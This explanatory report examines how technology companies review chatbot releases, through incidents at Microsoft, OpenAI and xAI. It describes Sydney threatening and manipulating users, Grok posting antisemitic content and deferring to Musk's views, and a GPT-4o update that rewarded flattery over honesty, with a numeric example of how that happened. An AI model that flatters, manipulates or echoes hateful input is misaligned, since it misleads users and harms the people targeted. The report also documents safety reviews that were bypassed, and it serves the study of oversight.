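# Internal controls on chatbot releases at large technology companies, and whether an engineering standard for them exists

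## What is a chatbot release, and what is an internal control?

A chatbot is a computer program that answers written or spoken messages in ordinary language. Examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing chat, Meta AI and xAI's Grok. A release makes a chatbot, or any change to its model, instructions, memory or filters, available to people outside the team that developed it. An internal control is a rule, check or assigned authority inside a company meant to prevent, detect or correct a failure. Auditors developed the idea for money, records and conventional software. It is harder to apply to chatbots, because much of their behavior comes from training rather than from code a programmer wrote.

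### The parts of a chatbot

A chatbot is built on a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text to predict which words come next. Predicting words is not enough to make an assistant, so companies train the model further in a stage called post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual steps (sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to please the user at the expense of truth or the user's good). OpenAI first trains the model on examples of ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses to a prompt, and OpenAI scores them with a set of reward signals and updates the model to make the higher-scoring kinds of response more likely. There may be separate signals for correctness, safety, and whether users like the answer. The relative weights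 of these signals shape how the finished chatbot behaves, and OpenAI calls choosing them a difficult question.

A chatbot consists of a model and the software around it. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) describes one such product, the chat service that the company added to its search engine in February 2023. When someone sent a message, the software passed it to the model together with the recent conversation, the top web search results and a "metaprompt". The metaprompt, which most companies call the system prompt, is a set of standing instructions that the company places before the user's conversation. It might, for example, tell the model to reply in the user's language of choice. Classifiers, which are filters that sort text into categories, flagged harmful messages and replies. Bing could then withhold the reply, change the topic or send the user to ordinary search results.

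Newer chatbots have more parts. Memory carries facts about the user from one conversation into later ones. Tools let the model browse the web or act in other programs. A router picks which of several models answers, and a setting determines how long a model reasons before it replies.

Companies can change nearly all of this without announcing a new model. OpenAI lists many such changes in two running public logs, *Model Release Notes* and *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, and Microsoft made others while Bing chat was in preview.

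| Part | A change under an existing name |
|---|---|
| Post-training | OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o between May 2024 and May 2025, aimed at personality and helpfulness |
| System prompt | On January 22, 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 Instant a more conversational default personality |
| Router | In October 2025 OpenAI began sending conversations with signs of acute distress to GPT-5 Instant, where it had used slower reasoning models |
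| Filters and limits | Microsoft changed Bing daily during its 2023 preview, partly to add or improve safeguards |
| Tools | In August 2026 OpenAI let the browser in ChatGPT Work, its product for longer tasks, act on some websites that require a login |

One name can also cover several versions at once. OpenAI noted in a footnote to *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for its September 2026 model, that the GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT's Chat tab differed slightly from the one in its other products. Two months later, OpenAI released a separate version of GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday conversation in the same tab, according to Europa Press's *OpenAI lanza una versión de GPT-6.2 Sol optimizada para conversaciones cotidianas* (2026).

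The Astra announcement also cautions that OpenAI ran its tests in a research environment or through its interface for developers, where the output may differ slightly from ChatGPT's because the system prompts and tools differ. A test result therefore applies to one combination of model, system prompt and tools, and whoever approves a release has to know whether the public will get the combination that was tested.

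### Kinds of release

In a limited test, a company releases a version to a small group of outsiders so that it can learn from them. Microsoft opened Bing chat through a waitlist, and during the preview the replies in very long sessions became repetitive, unhelpful or wrong in tone. In response, Microsoft capped the number of exchanges per session.

In a staged release, the company starts with a small group and widens access as results come in. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organizations and that paying ChatGPT subscribers were due to follow within days. At launch the model refused advanced cybersecurity requests, such as writing a working demonstration of an attack, but OpenAI planned to introduce looser safeguards over the following weeks through a program named Daybreak.

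A full launch reaches all the intended users at once. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents one model for the hardest projects and another for everyday work. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that both were released on November 17, 2026, in ChatGPT Work, the coding tool Codex and the developer interface at the same time. Outside testers with early access had complained that the models got stuck in loops and abandoned tasks. According to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026), OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux replied that the company had made substantial changes in the last three to four days and that some of the reviewers had probably missed them. If he was right, those reviewers had tested a product that behaved differently from the one released.

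Companies release quiet updates with little or no announcement because they expect few people to notice. One example is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI's *What to expect when models change* says that even subtle changes may affect how people experience a conversation. Companies sometimes make changes without realizing it. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2 Thinking's reasoning time in two settings because it had observed that users preferred faster replies. The same change mistakenly shortened reasoning time in the Extended setting, which is meant for people willing to wait for more depth. OpenAI restored that setting on February 4, so its users got less reasoning than they had asked for over 25 days.

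The smallest release is a prompt edit, which adds or removes a few words in the system prompt. Prompt changes preceded public failures of Grok in 2025. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a milder case in a coding assistant. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy, so on April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction that limited the text between steps to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no decline. Users still complained about quality, and when Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor. The company removed the instruction on April 20.

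### What auditors mean by internal control

*Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), usually known as the Green Book, is a good current statement of the auditors' vocabulary. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, adapted the book's principles from the framework of COSO, a committee of accounting and auditing associations. Federal agencies must follow the Green Book, and companies may choose to.

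GAO defines internal control as a process through which an organization's overseers, managers and staff obtain reasonable assurance that it will achieve its objectives. This assurance is not a guarantee, because even a well-designed system can fail through biased judgment, human error, managers overriding the rules or colleagues colluding. GAO also treats control as a continuous series of actions throughout the organization's work, so a single approval meeting would be only one of those actions.

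Preventive controls act before an unwanted event, and detective controls discover it afterward. Corrective controls, which many auditors count as a third type, repair the damage or the weakness that allowed it. GAO does not list them separately but treats correction as part of detection, because the value of detecting a problem depends on how quickly someone responds. Managers should consider prevention first because it is generally the most efficient use of money. Where a preventive control would be better but nobody can build one, GAO tells managers to strengthen and speed up detection.

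Segregation of duties keeps any one person from controlling every stage of a process, which guards against error as well as fraud. GAO suggests dividing the design, testing and implementation of computer systems among different people. It also expects every change to an existing system to go through a formal procedure of authorization, documentation, testing and independent review.

Suppose a bank adds scheduled payments to its app. Under the specification, a $50 payment set for the first of the month leaves the account once, on that day. Programmers write the code, and a tester who did not write it checks it against the specification, including awkward cases such as a payment date on a public holiday. A release manager outside the programming team reviews the results and approves the launch. These are preventive controls. Once the feature is live, a nightly program compares the payments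 customers scheduled with those that left their accounts, which is a detective control. If customers have paid twice, the bank restores the old version of the app and refunds them.

The release manager in this example has a veto, so the feature stays out of the app without that manager's approval. If the customer service team also tried the feature and found one screen confusing, its objection would be advice, and the launch would go ahead unless someone with authority acted on it. The company could truthfully say that both reviewed the product, but only a veto stops the launch if nobody else acts. A veto can also have limits. If a chief executive may overrule it, for instance, it matters whether the company records who did so and why. In the strict sense, a go/no-go decision is a recorded decision by a named person or body to release a version or withhold it.

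### When nobody wrote the behavior down

Some chatbot failures are ordinary software failures, and the bank's methods suit them. Anthropic had one in the same spring as its prompt edit. On March 26, 2026, it changed Claude Code to drop the model's older reasoning once when a session had been idle for more than an hour, which would make resuming cheaper. Because of a bug, the software dropped the reasoning at every later turn too, and Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive. The fault got past human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test and the staff's own use of the product, and Anthropic then needed more than a week to find the cause. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a note with the same title as Anthropic's report, pointed out that the fault was in the software around the models, not in the models themselves. The controls failed, but the standard was clear, because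 the code was supposed to clear the history only once. Engineers could find the faulty instruction, correct it and confirm the repair.

The length limit in the system prompt was a different sort of problem because it contained no bug. Anthropic deliberately asked for shorter text, but the model also became somewhat worse at coding, which nobody could have predicted from the wording. Anthropic found the effect by deleting lines of the prompt one at a time and measuring the results.

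Companies do write down their goals for chatbots. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, is ChatGPT's closest equivalent to the bank's specification. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section discouraging language that could contribute to a user's isolation or emotional reliance on the chatbot. This is harder to test than whether $50 left an account twice, which a tester can establish in a minute. Whether a chatbot encourages emotional reliance is a matter of degree and judgment, may show only over many conversations, and may differ between users. The written goals also influence training through examples and scores, which make some responses more likely than others, rather than being carried out directly like code.

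This weakens each type of control somewhat. Preventive testing covers a sample of conversations, while the public will have millions of different kinds, by Microsoft's estimate for Bing. Detection requires agreement on what sign of failure to watch for. Correction rarely means fixing one line of code, because the fault may not lie in any single line. GAO advises strengthening and speeding up detection where prevention falls short, and this advice applies especially to chatbots. Anthropic's remedies included both prevention and detection. It promised a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and better tools for reviewing those changes. For any change that might reduce the model's intelligence, it also promised a waiting period and a gradual rollout.

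### The evidence behind a release decision

An evaluation is a repeatable test of what a model can do or how it behaves. To measure harmful content in Bing, Microsoft's specialists wrote templates for conversations that might produce it, and a program simulated the user. GPT-4 then labeled the transcripts using guidelines that staff had refined until its labels largely agreed with human ones. In red teaming, people or programs deliberately search for harmful behavior. Red teaming can show that a failure is possible, but measurement is needed to estimate how often ordinary users will encounter it. Microsoft keeps the two activities separate.

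In an A/B test, a company gives two versions of a chatbot to different groups of users and compares how they respond. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and patterns of use. Since the users are members of the public, an A/B test is a small release and needs its own release decision.

A system card is a developer's public account of the tests it ran on a model. OpenAI publishes system cards for big launches and sometimes corrects them later. On September 22, 2026, more than two weeks after GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers about health, because it had set up the earlier test runs incorrectly.

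A rollback replaces a released version with an earlier one. In June 2025 OpenAI rolled back a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it. The company had meant to improve the length of the model's responses, but its automated monitoring detected a rise in content flags. Detection and correction both worked, but only after the public had used the new version for some days.

A test result, like a reviewer's judgment, can be binding or advisory. In May 2025 OpenAI described its safety evaluations as blocking, meaning a model could not launch without passing them. Most of these evaluations concerned harm that a malicious user might do. OpenAI also tested for deception and hallucination (confident false statements), but used those results mostly to track progress over time. In the same document, it committed to treating such behavior as grounds for blocking a launch.

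This raises three questions for any company that releases a chatbot to the public. What oversight should exist before a release, and who should be able to block the release? Why do firms with skilled staff and large testing programs misjudge their own products? And is there a mature engineering standard, like those for bridges or aircraft, that anyone could use to show that a chatbot is under control?

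## What happened when safety review was skipped?

By 2022 Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint board to review powerful new models before release. By 2025 xAI had a review process for changes to its chatbot's instructions. Microsoft and xAI each later admitted that a version had reached the public without going through the review, so the reviewers had no chance to spot any danger in it.

### Tay and Sydney

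On March 23, 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked with people on Twitter, and users soon got it to produce racist and sexist messages. Microsoft withdrew Tay about 16 hours later, according to a timeline in *What did they know, and when did they know it?* (2023) by Gary Marcus, a scientist and skeptic of current AI. The company apologized within days in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). Years later, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said the company had needed at the time to solve such problems "to avoid making similar sort of mistakes again" (Mollman, 2023, *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, Fortune).

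Microsoft added controls after Tay. It set up a red team for AI in 2018 and published a Responsible AI Standard in June 2022. Meanwhile, it was testing a chat feature code-named Sydney. Microsoft says the trials began in India in late 2020 with earlier models.

On November 23, 2022, a user in India named Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot called Sydney. By Gupta's account, the chatbot turned rude after Gupta compared it unfavorably with a robot named Sofia. When Gupta mentioned reporting it, it replied that nobody would listen and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed." Fortune could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but they are unlikely to be imitations because Gupta posted them almost three months before similar conversations became famous.

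In *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*, a Semafor article, Matsakis (2023) quotes a forum user other than Gupta who thought the bot "either needs to be removed or fixed completely". A customer service representative replied by asking whether the post was about Bing. Marcus found another complaint from December 5. After the launch, Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, wrote that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later conceded that the team's review of the feedback seemed to have missed some complaints.

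Auditors would call this a detective control that failed at its last step. Users noticed the fault and reported it on a Microsoft-owned site. The employee who read the report did not recognize the product, and the executive responsible for it did not know about the report.

In June 2023, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft earlier that year to slow the integration of its technology into Bing, according to TheWrap's *Microsoft ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)*. The Journal also reported that OpenAI specifically flagged "inaccurate or bizarre" responses, according to Roach's *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*. OpenAI supplied the model, but because Bing was Microsoft's product, Microsoft could launch it over OpenAI's objection. Microsoft also had a commercial reason to hurry, since some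 of its employees feared that ChatGPT would overshadow Bing.

Microsoft did test the new Bing before launch. The company says it began exploratory work on GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, in late summer 2022. Microsoft and OpenAI red-teamed the model without added safeguards to provoke harmful responses and learn what it could do. A separate team then attacked the finished Bing product over many rounds. Other testers used it without hostile intent, looking for weaknesses an ordinary person might run into. Microsoft also required users to log in, which discouraged abuse and let it act against people who broke the rules. Brad Smith, the company's president, said much of this work was unprecedented.

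The new Bing opened to a limited group of users in early February 2023. On the evening of February 14, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, talked with it for two hours. It called itself Sydney, said it loved him and tried to persuade him that he was unhappily married and should leave his wife. Roose wrote that the exchange left him "deeply unsettled" (Fortune, 2023). Microsoft soon limited users to five messages per chat and 50 a day, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service*. Bing also began to decline questions about its feelings or about Sydney. The caps prevented long conversations but did not fix the cause of the behavior. Microsoft relaxed them over the following months.

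### Could Microsoft have found it in the lab?

Scott told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". His claim has some merit, because Microsoft's simulated conversations came from templates written by its own specialists and so covered the harms they had thought of. Someone would have had to imagine a chatbot courting a married journalist before writing a template for it.

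But by February 2023 Microsoft had been testing Sydney with members of the public for about two years, and at least two of them had described its hostility on Microsoft's own forum. Limited trials like this one are meant to find problems that a lab cannot. Scott's claim is therefore a fair defense of the testers but a weak defense of the launch, since Microsoft could have learned of the problem by reading those posts.

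Outsiders could only guess at what caused Bing's hostile conversations. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, offered four possible explanations within days. Marcus added a fifth in an essay that Communications of the ACM republished. Both wrote before Microsoft had confirmed which model Bing used.

Narayanan suggested four possible explanations. Bing may have run on a new model, perhaps GPT-4, with no guardrails. Microsoft may have had a filter but found it too annoying for a working search engine. It may have switched the filter off on purpose during the limited release to get more feedback about what could go wrong. Or it may have relied on carefully written instructions to do the filtering and failed to foresee the result.

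Marcus suspected a technical failure. OpenAI had improved ChatGPT's behavior with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a post-training method in which people's judgments shape the reward signal. Marcus suggested that Microsoft might have tried to apply that existing training to a newer model, where it no longer worked. He compared this to a DeepMind program that set records at Atari games but failed when someone moved the paddle a few pixels. If he was right, a company could not assume that safety work on one model would carry over to the next, and would have to redo it each time.

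Each explanation implies a different failure of control. A company that switches off a filter to see what happens has made a deliberate go/no-go decision, and someone should answer for it. A company that trusts its written instructions too much has misjudged its evidence. Marcus's explanation would mean the company tested one combination of parts and shipped another.

Microsoft's later account confirms that Bing ran on GPT-4, as Narayanan had guessed. It also describes classifiers and a system prompt, which makes a completely unguarded model unlikely. However, Microsoft was changing Bing daily during the preview and last updated the account in April 2023, so the account cannot show exactly which safeguards were working on February 14. Microsoft blamed very long sessions, which its head of search, Jordi Ribas, said could "confuse the underlying chat model". That describes when the fault appeared,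 but not why the model could adopt such a tone.

### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that might have caught the problem earlier. Microsoft (2023) described it to the British government before that year's AI Safety Summit. The two companies set up the board's processes in 2021 because they expected to need a thorough review of safety and alignment before any law required one. They agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one needed a review before its first release or before either company put it into a product. Staff documented for the board how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks, in some cases with tests by outsiders. Microsoft then ran its own review of the finished product.

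On paper this was a strong preventive control because it came before release, involved both companies, and left a written record. But Microsoft's description omits who sat on the board and what would happen if the board refused.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI until he resigned in April 2024, gave the first public account of a release that bypassed the board. He told The New York Times that in 2022 Microsoft had quietly tested in India a new version of Bing that some OpenAI employees believed contained the then-unreleased GPT-4 (Roose, 2024). He had heard that Microsoft did not get the board's approval first. He also said that the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely toward users, and then did nothing to stop a wider rollout.

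### Which model ran in India?

Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first denied that the India tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it. The NZ Herald still carries the article as it stood before The New York Times updated it, so some readers will find only this first account.

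Microsoft reversed its position after publication. Shaw said the company had found, after more research, that Bing ran "a small flight that mixed in results from an early version" of what became GPT-4. A flight is a test that shows a new version of software to some users. Shaw confirmed that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand and said the board approved it later.

This is the best evidence, because it comes from the company that ran the test and goes against its interest. It also reconciles most of the other accounts. Starting in late 2020, Sydney ran in India on earlier models, and at some point in 2022 Microsoft used an early version of GPT-4 in some of its answers. A Wall Street Journal investigation, as Windows Central summarizes it, and a New Yorker investigation of April 2026 both name GPT-4 as the model Microsoft tested there without clearance. They are right if "GPT-4"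 includes an unfinished version. Roose's updated report shows that Microsoft's reversal came in 2024, not after the New Yorker article, as Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* has it.

It is still unknown whether Deepa Gupta was talking to GPT-4. The complaint matches the test in year and country, and Kokotajlo linked the test to reports of strange behavior. But a small test would have reached only some users, and the older models could have produced the same replies. It is also unclear which body Shaw meant by a "predecessor", because Microsoft dates the joint board's processes to 2021.

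OpenAI's directors seem to have known little about the India test. According to Madhyamam's summary of the New Yorker article, OpenAI had advised against it. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI board member, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI at the time, said the breach was "kind of completely ignored".

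There was a second discrepancy in the same period. A book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey says Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* recounts from an excerpt that Helen Toner, another director, later learned the safety board had approved only one. A board of directors is meant to check whether controls like this work, but these directors relied on the chief executive for their information. By Hagey's account, he gave them incomplete information and at least one wrong fact.

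### The testimony of May 2026

The safety board came up again in court. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had sued the company, Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. The trial opened in federal court in Oakland, California, in April 2026.

On May 6 the jury watched a video deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters 2026, The Verge) reported that Altman had once told her the legal department considered a safety board review unnecessary for a new model. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Futurism's *Under Oath*.

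Murati gave this answer under oath, about a conversation she had taken part in. Her account calls for some caution because she now runs a competing company, Thinking Machines Lab. But she was hardly trying to remove Altman in 2023. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports her testimony that he was "creating chaos" and had sometimes deceived her, but also that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors to justify firing him.

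Her statement concerns what Altman told her and does not by itself establish that the model was released to the public without review. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, made that claim about GPT-4 Turbo, a successor to GPT-4. He put it to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side had hired as an expert on nonprofit governance. Schizer, who had to assume that Molo's facts were true, said a board of directors could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

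Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified on May 7, the same day as Schizer. She described Microsoft's use of a version of GPT-4 in India before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. She said the model itself did not present a huge risk, but objected that the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", as TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports. Nothing in the public record of the India test contradicts her about the risk. Rude messages to a small group of users are a minor harm compared with the dangers the board existed to consider. But nobody had established this when the test began, because that was the purpose of the review, and if an organization can skip a check whenever the result looks likely to be harmless, the decision is left to whoever feels most confident.

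The jury also saw parts of McCauley's video deposition that day. She had joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in 2018 and resigned in November 2023, after the board fired Altman and he returned. She said OpenAI's structure was meant to resist pressure from investors, but it worked only if the company's leaders kept the directors informed. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she testified, according to a Local News Matters report carried by the Piedmont Exedra. She also spoke of growing doubts about whether the nonprofit board was exercising meaningful oversight of the commercial arm. Shivon Zilis, another former director, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT itself "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis now works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children.

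OpenAI and Altman answered mostly in general terms. In 2024 an OpenAI spokeswoman replied to the whistleblowers that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest A.I. systems". During the trial OpenAI argued that Musk was mainly trying to undermine a competitor of his own AI company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Altman took the stand on May 12 and said, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Microsoft's most specific reply on the India test remains Shaw's second statement from 2024. At the trial one of Microsoft's lawyers questioned Schizer's expertise on the ground that he knew nothing about AI technology. Schizer replied that he did not need that knowledge to judge a nonprofit board's duties.

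The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not have to decide whether Altman misled Murati or whether any model should have gone to the safety board. The testimony was given under oath and the other side could challenge it, but no court has ruled on it.

### Grok and the unauthorized modification

Musk presented himself at the trial as a leading advocate of AI safety, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, Campbell conceded that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, the company Musk founded in 2023. By then xAI's chatbot, Grok, had failed publicly several times. Anyone on the social network X can tag Grok's account in a post and get a public reply, so a change to Grok's system prompt can show up in thousands of public conversations within minutes.

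In February 2025, users discovered an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed the line, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, said an employee had added it without asking anyone for confirmation.

Three months later, something similar happened on a larger scale. On May 14, Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects such as baseball. In a statement on X the next day, xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of Grok's X account at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which xAI said violated its policies. The company did not name the person responsible, but acknowledged that they had circumvented its code review process for prompt changes.

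xAI promised three remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that outsiders could inspect every change. It would add checks to keep employees from modifying the prompt without review. And it would set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock for problems that its automated systems missed. The added checks were a preventive control and the monitoring team a detective one. Publication was a bit of both, since an employee might hesitate to make a change that the public would see.

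### The old instructions come back

The next failure came less than two months later. According to xAI, it changed code that fed into Grok's account on X at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, 2025, and the change unexpectedly brought back old instructions that the company had stopped using. Over the following hours, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI noticed the replies on the morning of July 8 and switched off the account's text replies at about 3:13 p.m., roughly 16 hours after the change. It published its explanation and an apology on July 12.

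xAI's engineers looked for the cause by removing and varying parts of the instructions and watching how the replies changed. Anthropic did much the same with Claude Code's length limit the following spring. The xAI engineers isolated a handful of lines. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its answer. A third told it to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging.

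Apart from the first, these lines could pass for ordinary writing advice. xAI concluded that together they led Grok to prioritize engaging answers over its other values and to echo whatever was already in the conversation, including hate speech. Matching the tone of a vile post meant writing another one. A reviewer reading the lines individually might well have approved them, and only a test on hostile threads would have shown their effect.

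xAI said that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. This is plausible, since the replies changed with the instructions. But a company releases the model and its instructions together, and a model that praises Hitler after a few lines about tone has a narrow margin of safety. The old instructions may not have been the only influence, either. A few days earlier xAI had added a line to Grok's published prompt telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, provided they were well substantiated. It removed that line on July 8 as well. The experiments that cleared or blamed particular lines were xAI's own.

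The failure also shows the limits of the promises xAI made in May. Extra review of prompt edits would not necessarily have caught this fault, because the instructions returned through a change in other code. Publishing the current prompt on GitHub would not have revealed old lines that the software added elsewhere. The monitoring team should have helped, but by xAI's own timeline the company noticed the problem only the next morning and did not switch the replies off until mid-afternoon. xAI then deleted the old instructions, restructured the system, and replayed the threads that had provoked the worst replies to confirm that the fault was gone. It also reported adding monitoring and pre-release steps.

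### Did the fixes hold?

xAI launched a new model, Grok 4, on July 9, one day after the shutdown. By July 15 it had to correct two more faults. When someone asked Grok 4 for its surname, it had none to give, so it searched the web, found the jokes about the previous week and answered "MechaHitler". When someone asked for its opinion, it sometimes reasoned that, as a product of xAI, it should look up what Musk or the company had said on the subject. xAI changed the prompt again and published the new text. These faults had a different cause from the one on July 7, but a trial with a few hundred ordinary questions would probably have turned them up.

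The most serious later incident began in late December 2025, when users on X asked Grok to edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or less, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. On January 9, 2026, X restricted Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers. It did not announce until January 14 that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

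The narrow fixes may have worked, since none of these later failures is known to have come from an employee evading prompt review or from old instructions being accidentally restored. But xAI did not keep the broader promise of better checks before release. People had been using image generators to undress strangers for years, so this misuse was easy to foresee, but xAI released an editing tool that did it on request.

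### What each case lacked

The India test broke a written requirement at both companies to submit new models for review. Microsoft's thresholds covered the use of a new model in a product, which includes an early GPT-4 in live search results unless the companies privately treated small tests as something less than a release. Microsoft's engineers could send real users' questions to the model without any proof that the board had approved it. The companies lacked a simple barrier, such as a deployment system that refuses to connect a new model to the public until someone enters a recorded approval. The board's later approval came too late to act as a barrier because users had already been exposed to the model.

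Murati's testimony points to a weakness in requiring review only in some circumstances, which is that someone has to decide whether those circumstances apply. By her account, she heard that decision from the executive with the most to gain from a quick launch, who was relaying a legal opinion. If the lawyers had sent a written opinion directly to the safety board, it would have been much harder to misreport.

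Microsoft did carry out reviews before launching Bing in February 2023, but neither the complaints from India nor OpenAI's reported warning could delay the launch.

In May 2025, xAI required staff to submit prompt changes for review, but one person could bypass the requirement. In July, the company had no review that treated a small change in surrounding code as a chatbot release and tested the whole product before the change went live. Such a review would at least have made someone look at Grok's answers before the public did. OpenAI did check its model's answers before updating GPT-4o in April 2025, but still released a version it had to withdraw within days.

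## What happened when reviewers looked and the product still failed?

OpenAI reviewed its April 2025 GPT-4o update in several ways, and the people who tested it by hand had doubts. The company released it anyway and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. At Meta, lawyers, policy staff, engineers and the chief ethicist approved a rulebook that let chatbots hold romantic conversations with children. Neither failure required anyone to evade a review, as Microsoft did with Bing in India and an xAI employee did with Grok.

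### OpenAI's review, step by step

OpenAI says its engineers often test many small adjustments to a model independently, combine them into one updated model and evaluate the result for launch. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that engineers made many versions with slightly different recipes. OpenAI kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety.

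OpenAI's description of its process begins with offline evaluation, in which staff run a model on fixed sets of test questions without involving the public. The questions cover mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. OpenAI uses the scores to estimate how useful people will find the model. The April update generally did well, even on the tests of behavior.

Next, experienced model designers who know the Model Spec well talk with the new model and judge whether its replies seem helpful and respectful. OpenAI informally calls these spot checks "vibe checks". They rely on judgment and taste, and are meant to catch what automated tests miss. This time, some testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off.

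The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. A chatbot that refuses to help a terrorist can still confirm a frightened person's false belief that his neighbors are spying on him. OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health, but after the release users reported that ChatGPT had endorsed a decision to stop taking medication. The company's postmortem does not explain how the health tests missed this. Questions about medicines may not show how a model responds to someone who announces a decision and hopes for approval.

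OpenAI reserved red teaming for frontier models and for products that introduced risky new features. GPT-4o was almost a year old, and the company expected the changes to be fairly subtle, so the update may not have qualified.

In the A/B test, a small number of users tried the candidates. Four employees told the Times that users preferred the answers from one version, which employees called HH, and that more of them returned each day with it. By then the daily or weekly return rate had become an important measure for Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who oversaw the update.

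### How approval came to outweigh honesty

The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers this signal often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, since people may like a reply for agreeing with them. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

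An invented example shows how this can happen. A user asks a chatbot to assess a business plan with a serious flaw. An honest answer, which points out the flaw, scores 0.8 for quality and 0.6 for user approval. A flattering answer scores 0.6 for quality and 0.9 for approval. Training gives approval a weight of w and quality the remaining weight, 1 − w, so the total scores are:

- Honest answer: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.6w = 0.8 − 0.2w
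- Flattering answer: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The two totals are equal when w is 0.4. Above that, the flattering answer scores higher, and training makes flattery more likely.

Now suppose two teams each propose a new approval signal with a weight of 0.25. One team uses thumbs ratings, and the other uses people's choices between two answers shown side by side. Each team tests its signal alone, finds that the honest answer still scores higher, and passes the signal. The company then adds both signals to the same model, which raises the total weight on approval to 0.5.

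| Signals added | Weight on approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer | Training prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Honesty |
| Either one alone | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.675 | Honesty |
| Both together | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 | Flattery |

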